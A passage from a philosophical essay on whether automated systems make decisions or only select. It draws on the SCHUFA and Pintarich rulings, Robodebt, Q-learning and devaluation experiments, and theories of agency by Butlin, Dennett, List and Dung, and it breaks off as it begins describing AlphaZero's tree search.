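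Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording that would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The version the CJEU interpreted remains in force until the institutions adopt a new text.

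### What a legal classification can show

The judges in the SCHUFA case interpreted the word "decision" in the light of the law's purpose, which was to protect people from certain risks, so their judgment does not prove that algorithms make decisions. Similarly, the US Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables for a tariff in 1893, which gave botanists no reason to reclassify them. A court that interprets a statute with a different purpose may reach a different result, as an Australian court did with a computer-generated letter about a tax debt.

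The CJEU also did not identify a program as the decider. Article 22 concerns decisions *based on* automated processing, and the duties fall on the company that controls the data. Hill could accept the entire judgment without changing her account of procedures.

The legal concept of a decision also differs from the concept of a practical decision. Whether SCHUFA's score counts as a decision in law depends on what a bank does with it, whereas the fire officer who ordered his crew out of the house would have made his decision even if they had all ignored him. The judges' concept is much closer to selection, because both depend on what the output goes on to control. The law also requires the consequences to be serious for the person concerned.

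For the same reason, the facts behind the ruling are more useful to a philosopher than the court's classification. If a low score leads to refusal in almost every case, SCHUFA's calculation and the banks' cut-offs together select who gets credit, whoever the contracts name as the decision-maker. That is evidence about what controls the outcome, and it would be just as good if the judges had ruled the other way. The judgment also shows that people can have a strong interest in having a selection explained and in contesting it, even when nothing in the system that produced it resembles an intention.

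## A tax letter that a court held was not a decision

In December 2014, the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel nearly all the interest on his tax debt. He paid the amount stated in the letter, but the tax office kept demanding the interest. Two of three Australian appeal judges held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest, because no official had reached that conclusion. The European judges in the SCHUFA case, by contrast, held that an automated score could be a decision.

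The computer system used a letter template, not machine learning. The case matters because the majority stated a general test for what a decision is, and the third judge argued that the test was becoming outdated.

### How the letter came about

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a taxpayer who had filed four years of returns late. By November 2014, Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to remit, or cancel, all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer who had the legal power to grant it in full but believed he could remit no more than $75,000.

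The two men spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, he told Pintarich to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for the terms in writing so that he could show them to his bank.

Celantano keyed some information into a template for bulk letters, one of hundreds available. The system produced the letter and sent it from another location before he had read it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest to that date. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. Pintarich's bank lent him money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on the due date.

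The tax office turned down most of Pintarich's request in May 2015, told him in August that it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 agreed to remit part of the interest. He challenged this last decision in court, arguing that the letter had already remitted the interest, so officials had exercised their power and could not decide the matter again.

### A conclusion and an act that expresses it

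All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still dismissed his appeal. They held that a decision to remit interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. They found that no conclusion had been reached, so the letter was not a decision even if it met the second requirement.

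They took this test from *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs*, a refugee case. In June 1998, a tribunal member signed his decision and handed it to the registry staff. Later that day, the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. Justice Finn held that the member was no longer free to consider them. Finn wrote that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then performing an overt act that makes the conclusion final, so that the decision-maker cannot reopen it at will. Three appeal judges accepted this description in 2000, though they differed over how it applied to the facts.

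The dispute in *Semunigus* was about whether the tribunal member's act was final enough; nobody doubted that he had reached a conclusion. Pintarich's case was about whether there was any conclusion behind the act. Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged this difference but saw no reason why Finn's description should not cover both cases.

They relied on the trial judge's findings that Celantano had reached no conclusion on remission. To decide on remission, he would have had to consider the request, the reasons for it and whether the legal criteria applied, and satisfy himself that he had the authority. He had done none of this when the letter went out. He had concluded only that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay. His later behaviour was consistent with this. In February 2015 he told the accountant that the office was still reviewing the request, and in April he wrote a memorandum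 recommending that a senior officer refuse most of it.

A functionalist would look for the same kind of evidence. If Celantano had decided to remit the interest, that decision should have guided what he did next, and he would have closed the file. Finn's description also requires finality, which commitment does not. An official can no longer change his mind once he has performed the overt act, whereas a walker who has committed to a path still can.

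### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed that Finn had fairly described what making a decision generally involves, but said the description could not serve as a test. Finn was explaining when a decision becomes final. Also, in most cases of this type, judges are separating valid decisions from invalid ones, so they do not need to identify the minimum that both share.

One of Kerr's counterexamples came from Western Australia, where a local council had received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. A court held that by approving one, the council had also decided to refuse the other, even without explicitly thinking about the refusal. Kerr added that a person's decision may not match her intentions. A court order that fails, through a slip, to express what the judge meant is still a decision, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting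 such slips.

Moshinsky and Derrington replied that the polo case concerned a different legal issue and unusual facts. They accepted that Finn's statement might not apply to every issue, which makes it hard to treat as a definition. But the polo case is not enough to support Kerr's view. The council did reach a conclusion about one application, and the refusal of the other followed from it, whereas nothing Celantano had concluded implied that Pintarich owed no more interest. The case shows that a decision-maker need not think separately about everything she decides, but she may still have to think about something relevant.

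Kerr argued more broadly that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static" when machines can do part or all of the work. Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and people became involved only if somebody asked for a review.

Kerr proposed that judges should ask whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the resulting act as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. Celantano's letter passed because he had the authority, the tax office had assigned him the request, and he meant to create and send a letter. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown such a letter by pointing to what they privately had in mind. Pintarich's bank had also relied on the letter.

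Kerr's reasoning depends little on the computer. He said that the position would be the same if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with the error in it, and signed it without checking. In his view the decision was an official's, even though its content was not what the official intended, and he did not suggest that the template had decided anything.

### Whether "mental process" names a role

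Both opinions can be restated as claims about a functional role. For the majority, the role begins with a request and the reasons for it. Considering these produces an inner state, the conclusion, which must then cause an act that expresses it and closes the matter. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date, and a letter went out, but no conclusion about remission produced the sentence about interest.

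The role Kerr describes starts when an authorised official receives a matter to deal with. It ends with an act that outsiders would take for a decision, which they can then rely on and the agency cannot simply renounce. He requires little in between. As a theory of mental states, this would have the same weakness as behaviourism, since two officials could send identical letters with different conclusions in mind. But Kerr was describing an institutional kind, closer to Fodor's monetary exchanges than to pain. A cheque can make a payment even if the person who signed it was thinking of a different sum. The two sides could therefore each be right about one sense of "decision" while disagreeing about which sense the tax law requires.

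The phrase "mental process" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more for machines. It could mean whatever fills the middle part of the role the majority described, or it could mean only one realiser of that part, human thinking. The trial judge's list of what Celantano failed to do describes what a process does, such as attending to reasons, applying criteria and checking one's authority, and doesn't mention a brain.

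Suppose a human typist had added the sentence about interest by mistake. A human mind would have been involved at every stage, yet nobody would have concluded that the tax office should cancel the interest, and the majority would presumably have ruled the same way. A human realiser is therefore not enough for a decision. Now suppose a program had read the request, weighed Pintarich's long divorce and his delay against the legal criteria, concluded that remission was fair, and written the letter for that reason. The program arguably carried out a "mental process" if that term names a role, but not if it names a human realiser.

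The majority did not have to choose between these readings, because no person or program had considered whether to remit the interest by the time the letter went out. They looked for a conclusion only in the minds of the Deputy Commissioner and his delegates, but this may be because those were the people with the power to remit it. Someone without that power could not have remitted the interest by studying the file and reaching a conclusion.

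The majority also did not settle how much thinking a decision requires. The trial judge had called for "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", while the majority referred only to a mental process of reaching a conclusion. An experienced tax officer might recognise a request as typical and grant it at once, much as fire officers give orders without comparing options. That would fit the majority's wording better than the trial judge's.

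If the template printed the same sentence about the interest whatever Celantano typed, it had no alternative output to select on that point. The evidence did not establish which template he had used.

### What the ruling means for people who deal with agencies

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal from Pintarich. The legal scholar Anna Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called the refusal a missed opportunity. She reports that a senator then asked the tax office how people could trust its letters. One of its commissioners promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

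Ng and O'Sullivan, in *Deliberation and automation* (2019), use the case to argue that judges should interpret existing principles of administrative law flexibly or develop new ones. They object that the majority's narrow conception of a decision gives too little weight to people's ability to challenge unlawful government action. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), agrees and prefers Kerr's approach. She notes that the majority expected an official to think about the matter, yet no rule requires officials to check what an automated system sends in their names. She also warns that fully automated discretionary decisions may fall outside one of the main routes to judicial review. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, call this a "perverse incentive", since an agency could avoid scrutiny by removing people from the process.

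An agency might not gain as much as this suggests, because an output that is not a decision may also lack the legal force of one. But Kerr noted that many invalid decisions have practical effects until somebody gets a court to set them aside. A person who receives an official demand may simply pay it.

These are good reasons for courts to be able to review automated outputs, but they are not evidence that a template, or any other system, decides. A legislature could meet the critics' concern by letting people challenge "decisions and automated outputs", without taking a view on whether the outputs are decisions.

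The legal scholar David Tan has developed Kerr's test further, in work whose abstract appears on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Under his "manifestation principle", an algorithm's output can count as a decision if outsiders would understand the supervising agency's conduct as the product of a thinking person. This may be a sensible rule for courts, but the appearance of thought is at most a sign that something has made a decision.

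### Statutes that treat a program's output as an official's decision

Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a deeming provision, a clause that requires courts to treat one thing as another. Many Australian statutes authorise a computer program to make certain decisions and treat them as the responsible official's. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Huggins cites a journalist's 2017 list of 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on behalf of officials.

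Such a clause determines who is responsible for an output and what legal effects the output has. Parliament could attach the same effects to the output of a sophisticated model, a one-line program or a coin toss, so the clause is no evidence about what happens inside the system.

The wording of a deeming provision can even bring back the original problem. If it deems *a decision made by a program* to be an official's decision, a judge may first have to find that the program made one. Under the majority's test, she would then have to ask whether a program can reach a conclusion through a mental process. If the clause referred to the program's output instead, she could apply it without resolving that question.

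Legal authority to automate decisions doesn't make the results lawful either. Australian social security law explicitly permits automated decisions, but the Robodebt system still went badly wrong. From 2016, it estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging annual tax data, and treated many of them as owing money unless they could prove otherwise. Many recipients had irregular earnings, so an average was poor evidence of what they had earned in a given fortnight. According to Huggins, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week about apparent discrepancies, whereas officials checking by hand had previously identified about 20,000 cases a year. In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement worth at least $1.8 billion.

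### Australian reform by late 2026

The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in 2023. It called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, in August 2025. The government later put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

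By September 2026, Australia still had no general statute on automated government decisions. On 7 September, a member of Parliament introduced a private bill to create one. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as Australia's first mandatory framework for automated decisions in government. The bill would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and would let humans override it. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards.

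A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when agencies and organisations covered by the Privacy Act take on a new duty, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). The privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes the duty as a transparency obligation in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026).

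People who draft new laws already have to consider what kind of decision a computer may make. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns that Senate committees will ask whether an automated decision is discretionary or evaluative, and whether the system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly where each case needs judgement on its merits. Remitting interest is a decision of this kind, because an official may do it where it would be "fair and reasonable" in special circumstances. Huggins argues that such a decision cannot be reduced to rules of the form "if this, then that". Her objection is about what a process can do, so it applies equally to a clerk following a checklist. Whether a system that learned from past cases could do better is a separate question.

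### Taking a decision and determining an action

Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, offers a different way to say that machines choose without deciding in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012). He reserves "decision taking" for an act that an agent performs in a particular role, with explicit intentions and an expectation of how the decision will help to fulfil them. The act also produces a tangible piece of information, the decision outcome, which may lead others to put it into effect. Signing a contract to buy a used car is an example.

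Most choices do not meet this standard. A driver who sees a traffic light turn red must choose whether to stop, and a customer whom nobody is serving must choose whether to keep waiting. Bergstra calls this "action determination". He thinks software agents constantly determine actions but seldom take decisions, because they can behave intelligently without keeping explicit records of their intentions, expectations and decision outcomes. He also finds it hard to imagine a program acting in a role with authority unless it impersonates a human. He regards decision taking as an advanced but not inaccessible feature for software agents.

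By this standard, Celantano took a decision about the payment date. He acted in an official role, intended to give Pintarich time, and issued a document that others acted on. The sentence about interest was also part of a tangible outcome that others acted on, but it did not reflect any intention of his. Bergstra's definition therefore supports the majority's result. Bergstra treats a decision as an act distinct from its outcome, a point he develops in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011). The trial judge had similarly held that the letter could be evidence of a decision but was not the decision.

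Deeming provisions weaken one of Bergstra's reasons for doubting that software takes decisions, because they give a program's output official authority without requiring the program to pass as a person. But Bergstra's account also requires a decision-maker to have intentions and expectations, which a statute cannot give a program.

Bergstra's definition also excludes a great deal of human behaviour, and he calls it "exotic". In *Decision Taking as a Service* (2012), he denies that making up one's mind before acting is decision taking, and he excludes commands given on the fly because they leave no tangible outcome. Under this definition, neither the officer who shouted for his crew to leave the burning house nor Magic Johnson, when he held on to the ball, took a decision. Yet both may have made practical decisions. If software agents only determine actions in Bergstra's sense, they are in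 the same category as the officer and Johnson, and it remains open whether they respond to reasons as those two did.

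## A reward-trained agent that does not look ahead

The tax office's template produces the same letter however its earlier letters turned out, and the bank's classifier changes only if somebody retrains it. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward in future. It is a better candidate for a decision-maker than the template or the classifier, because the results of its past actions affect what it does next. But many of these agents never represent the result of an action before taking it.

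### Choosing between left and right

An agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions. One common way to learn a policy is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent stores a number, Q(s, a), for each action a that it can take in each situation s. This number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. The agent normally takes the action with the highest number, though during training it sometimes tries another at random. It then updates the number for the action it took:

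Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value of any action available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

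Suppose an agent goes left or right, receives a reward, and starts again. Nothing follows from either action, so the future term is zero. Past rewards have given it Q(left) = 8 and Q(right) = 5, and α is 0.5. Somebody now removes the reward on the left. The agent still goes left, because 8 is more than 5, and receives nothing:

Q(left) ← 8 + 0.5(0 + 0 − 8) = 4

On the next trial it goes right, since 5 is more than 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have gone left five times before switching.

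Another kind of agent stores what each action produces separately from what each product is worth. If it is told that the product on the left is now worthless, it calculates 0 for left and 5 for right, and immediately goes right. Without that information it would go left, as the Q-learner does, so a fair comparison requires telling both agents. The Q-learner cannot use the information because its value of 8 for left combines what going left produces with how good that product is, and it stores neither separately. That value can change only if the Q-learner goes left again. Researchers call the Q-learner model-free and the agent that predicts outcomes model-based.

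A model-free agent can still learn to take actions that are rewarded only later. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a simulation study of habits, uses a task in which an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it presses a lever and then enters a food magazine. If a Q-learner starts with all its values at zero, with α at 0.5 and γ at 1, the first time it presses and enters, the value of entering rises to 0.5 but the value of pressing stays at zero. The second time, the update for pressing includes that 0.5 as its future term, which raises the value of pressing to 0.25. The third time, the value of pressing reaches 0.5. The agent learns to press the lever even though pressing never directly produces a reward, and it does so without representing the food.

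### Rats and food that had turned unpleasant

Psychologists wanted to know whether a rat that presses a lever for food is like the Q-learner or like the agent that predicts outcomes. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food regardless of what they did. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in the other. The researchers then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, so that they developed an aversion to it. This was the lever food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Both groups could then press the lever, but it no longer produced anything.

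The rats had to be tested without food. If the lever had still delivered it, a rat could have learned by pressing that the lever now led to something nasty, just as the Q-learner learns that there is nothing on the left. Because the test had no food, both groups had the same experience at the lever throughout. A pure Q-learner would therefore have behaved the same way in either group, since its value for pressing would have started the test at the same level and fallen at the same rate.

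The experimental rats pressed less than the control rats. Adams and Dickinson confirmed with a further test that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion in the control rats did not explain the difference. The natural explanation is that the experimental rats had learned separately that the lever produced this food and that the food was now unpleasant, and combined the two.

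Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it responds to a change in the value of its outcome in this way, and habitual if it does not. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, a report of experiments on people, summarises a theory that new behaviour is goal-directed at first, but that after much repetition in similar conditions a cue comes to trigger the response directly. This saves effort but makes the behaviour harder to adjust. Adams found support for the theory in later work with rats, in which extensive training made lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. Similarly, a person on the first morning of a new job may turn at the junction towards her old office, even though she knows she now works elsewhere.

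The effect of longer training is less dependable than the basic result. The rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* showed the reverse pattern, with sensitivity to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after two or eight. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining, although others have since reported success.

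A failed test is also harder to interpret than a passed one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when the devaluation has not fully worked. A subject that still rather likes the food has a reason to keep pressing. A drop in pressing is good evidence that the animal has stored something about the outcome. The same rat may also be sensitive to devaluation early in training and insensitive later, so an animal need not be permanently goal-directed or habitual.

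For a functionalist, the experiment can reveal inner states without examining the brain. Two rats may press a lever at the same rate throughout training for different reasons, and the difference appears only when the value of the food changes. One can read the Q-learner's program and see in advance that it will fail the test.

### Learning as a source of goals

The Q-learner may still have goals in some sense, even though it fails the test. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can turn a system into an agent with goals, unlike supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

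He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. It already has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and it learns to peck in that state. It learns this partly *because* the state goes with red pellets, so that pecking then gets it food. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action.

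Butlin thinks this condition is too weak, because an image classifier can satisfy it. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but a heart also has a function, pumping blood, without being an agent.

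On Butlin's account, AlexNet has no way to learn from the consequences of its outputs. Its training supplies the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward, which does not specify what it should have done, and its action helps determine the next situation. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and that learning is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.

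The agent at the lever meets this condition. It presses because pressing has led to a situation where entering the magazine is rewarded. Explaining the press by what it contributes to reward over the whole episode attributes a goal to the whole system instead of a function to one of its parts. The goal is the system's own in the sense that its learning history sets the standard for whether its actions succeed or fail. In the same way, hearts have the function of pumping because past hearts that pumped helped their owners survive and reproduce.

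Butlin adds that he is not using "goal" in the sense that contrasts goal-directed with habitual behaviour. We can therefore say without contradiction that the agent at the lever has a goal and acts purely from habit.

The system that chooses between left and right does not qualify as an agent. Its task is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Butlin holds that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, because the situation is the same on every trial and the system has nothing to gain by exploiting the effect of one action on the next. The same program with the same update rule can therefore become an agent if it learns at the lever, but not if it learns only to go left or right. On his view, agency depends on what a system has learned from as well as on how it learns, so we cannot tell whether a system is an agent by inspecting its algorithm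 alone.

Both systems make selections, which do not require agency. In each case the action depends on which stored value is highest, and it determines what the system encounters next. Neither system makes a commitment. After pressing the lever, the agent compares the values stored for its new situation and enters the magazine because entering has the highest value, not because it is carrying out an earlier intention. The stored values persist and guide its behaviour until experience revises them, but the agent did not arrive at them by weighing options and settling what to do. They are more like the driver's tendency to turn at the junction than like the walker's choice of path.

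### Explaining the agent by its beliefs and desires

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett took a different approach, in which a system's history does not matter. People take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when they predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it will act sensibly given them. He defined an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

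The thermostat is the standard test of this definition. Someone who says that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer can correctly predict that the heating will come on. Dennett took this description seriously, arguing that a thermostat differs only in degree from systems with more senses, more possible responses and richer connections to the world. He also challenged Dretske to explain why learning should be necessary, when evolution or an engineer could produce the same arrangement of inner states and behaviour. Butlin replies that without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett could have accepted the thermostat as a limiting case, so this reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares his approach.

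Taking the intentional stance towards the agent that goes left or right works well while the rewards stay the same. "It wants the reward and believes that the larger one is on the left" then predicts its behaviour. But anything with that desire would go right if told that the left is empty, and the agent still goes left. Saying instead that it likes going left gives the correct prediction, but adds nothing to the observation that 8 is more than 5. By Dennett's standard, the agent is at best an intentional system of the thermostat's kind, and calling its selection a decision slightly overstates what it does.

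The stance is more useful for a larger Q-learner. DQN (2015) combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do, using the screen's pixels as input and the score as reward. A spectator who assumes that it is trying to return the ball can predict a great deal that she could never work out from its millions of connection strengths. Yet DQN is as model-free as the agent that goes left or right, so a system can be worth describing in terms of beliefs and desires even if it does not look ahead.

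List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, develops Dennett's approach into three conditions for free will:

- *intentional agency*: the system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- *alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action open to it;
- *causal control*: those states make the difference to what it does.

He treats a good explanation in these terms as evidence that a system really has the capacities, so he does not have to say that they exist only in the observer's interpretation. He also allows that an agent's evaluation of its options may be "fast and instinctive", so the lack of look-ahead does not immediately disqualify a Q-learner.

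The agent passes the test for causal control most easily. According to List, a state makes the difference to an action if the action would not have happened without it and would still happen with it in similar circumstances. If the agent had not valued left above right, it would not have gone left, and whenever it does value left above right, it goes left.

Whether the agent has alternative possibilities is a more complicated question, because its program may be deterministic. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete description of the hardware may leave only one next step, while a description in terms of agency leaves several. That is plausible for a person, whose beliefs and desires can be the same in many different brain states. But a higher-level description of this agent includes little besides its two stored values, 8 and 5, and these leave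 only one possible action unless the agent is still exploring at random. The agent still has two options in the ordinary sense that it would have gone right if its values had been different.

Intentional agency is the hardest condition for the small Q-learner to meet. List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. The Q-learner ranks actions, and each number in its ranking combines information about what things are like with information about what is to be achieved. It therefore probably has no free will by List's standard and does not make the kind of choice he describes, in which a system evaluates its options from the perspective of a goal. If the system's beliefs and desires count as its reasons, such a choice would be more than a selection and close to a practical decision. DQN also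 stores values of actions, but it has a better claim to intentional agency because describing it as having beliefs and desires explains much more of what it does.

### Degrees of agency and acting for reasons

Some of these disagreements may persist only because people expect a single answer to whether something is an agent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) instead describes agency as a profile along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. He considers it a virtue of this account that it makes agency multiply realisable. Researchers might discover that only brains can support agency, but the definition should not settle this in advance.

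The agent at the lever has an uneven profile. It is goal-directed in a minimal sense that Dung takes from Dennett, because describing it as seeking food helps to predict its behaviour. It does not reach the higher level, which requires separate representations of outcomes and their value. Dung mentions devaluation experiments as a way to test for these. The agent is fairly autonomous, since it learned what to do rather than having its behaviour built in. It has little effect on the world if the lever exists only in a simulation. It has a minimal capacity for planning because Dung, following Butlin, requires only a learned sensitivity to instrumental value for this. That is a generous use of "planning", since the agent never represents the next step.

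The Q-learner does not act for reasons, which is the dimension that matters most for practical decision. For this, Dung requires belief-like states, which can combine with different desires and change in response to new evidence. He suggests that a system with such states acts for reasons if it can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The Q-learner's value of 8 cannot combine with a new desire, as the devaluation example shows, and the agent cannot reflect on it.

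Butlin has since set a less demanding standard. As Dung reports, he argued in 2023 that model-based reinforcement learners act for reasons, because they represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and choose on that basis. On his view, they therefore act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung objects that this describes only the higher level of goal-directedness. The brain also calculates the outcomes of movements in ways a person cannot notice or reflect on, and Dung doubts that such a calculation gives the person a reason.

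This objection is fair, but a requirement of reflection threatens to exclude the officer in the burning house, who could not have said what the heat and the quiet meant. Dung can answer that the officer was able to reflect on his reasons later, and perhaps reject them. The Q-learner cannot do this, and it also fails Butlin's lower standard because it does not represent facts that favour going left, such as that there is food there. It stores its past rewards for going left only as a number, which stays the same even when the food is gone and the agent has received that information. Someone might still object that the Q-learner goes left because of those rewards, and that they were an excellent reason, but the stored number does not represent that reason as a fact.

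The officer differs from the Q-learner because his order was connected to other things he knew, not because of speed, since he also acted quickly. On either account of reasons, the Q-learner makes selections but no practical decisions.

Other philosophers would not call the Q-learner an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one acted in different ways. The definition is meant to cover both natural and artificial systems, but the Q-learner lacks this ability. A rat that presses a lever from habit could still be an agent, because it may have the ability without using it then.

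The philosopher Danielle Swanepoel sets a stricter standard in "Does Artificial Intelligence Have Agency?" (2021), where she requires deliberation for agency. Comparing 8 with 5 is not deliberation in Shepherd's sense, because the system can neither recombine its representations nor call them up without a prompt. By this standard, it still selects an option but does not decide as an agent does. Predicting outcomes would not meet her standard either, because a program that multiplies the probabilities of outcomes by fixed values can pass a devaluation test without considering whether those values are worth pursuing.

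If she requires only an ability to deliberate, she avoids Arpaly and Schroeder's regress, and her requirement rules out the Q-learner but not the driver who turned towards her old office. The driver went the wrong way without deciding to, but she can notice the mistake, think about it and turn round.

### An agent that has stopped learning

Engineers often train a system until it performs well and then freeze its policy before using it. If they do this to the agent that goes left or right, α is in effect zero. When the reward on the left disappears, the update leaves the 8 unchanged, and the agent goes left forever, even after it has experienced the change.

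Butlin's distinction depends on learning, but he holds that a trained system remains an agent after it stops learning. He prefers to start from actions, which are outputs with the right sort of cause, rather than define agents by their present capacity to learn. A system trained at the lever and then frozen still presses because pressing led to the magazine during training, so it still acts and has a goal. The same reasoning implies that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

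In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise the habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task instead of as adaptation. If adaptation is central to being an agent, the system loses something important when it stops learning.

Practical decision does not require continued learning. Someone whose brain injury prevents her from forming new memories can still decide to make tea instead of coffee because her guest dislikes coffee, even if she will not remember this tomorrow. So the frozen Q-learner's failure to make such decisions does not come from freezing. Even while it was learning, it could not take account of a known change in an outcome. Freezing stops it from correcting itself by trial and error, but its selections still depend on its stored values in the same way.

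A system that learns by imitation is a harder case for Butlin. Suppose an engineer records what the frozen agent does in every situation and uses supervised learning to train another program to do the same. By chance, the second program ends up with the same table of numbers. Butlin holds that such a mimic is not an agent, because its training compared its outputs with the correct answers and was never sensitive to where an action would lead. Any such sensitivity was in the process that produced the training data.

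The two programs now press the lever in the same circumstances, and would do so in any possible circumstances. If deciding depends only on a system's present causal role, then either both decide or neither does. Dennett's stance also treats them alike, since whatever predicts one program's behaviour predicts the other's. Butlin's account has to distinguish them by their pasts, much as Block's newly made duplicate differs from the original in not remembering the bar mitzvah. Butlin accepts that, likewise, a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

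The difference in history matters because it affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the original agent picked up a useless habit of pressing the lever twice. An imitator that pressed only once would get the food faster, but it would have failed at what its training selected for, which was matching the original. A reward-trained agent that pressed only once would have done better. Butlin therefore has grounds for saying that the reward-trained agent has the goal of getting food and the imitator does not. But the difference in history affects the standards that apply to their selections, not whether they select.

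The position is harder to defend if somebody copies the original agent's table to another computer, because copying a file is no more sensitive to instrumental value than training an imitator is. Butlin could reply that the copied table is still a product of the original learning, as a gene in a young animal is a product of selection among its ancestors, whereas the imitator's table comes from a different learning process with a different standard. In that case, two computers running identical tables may differ in whether they have a goal because of how somebody transferred the numbers, and nobody could discover this by watching the machines or inspecting their contents.

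## Chess programs with and without search

Some chess programs simulate thousands of continuations before they move, while others play well without simulating any. Comparing them separates two meanings of "deliberation": a visible procedure for going through the options, and an inner process that depends on what each option would lead to. The Q-learner that goes left or right has neither the procedure nor the process.

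### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each legal move, called the move's prior. The second is an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

These outputs guide a procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it as a series of simulated games that start from the current position. Each simulation has three steps:

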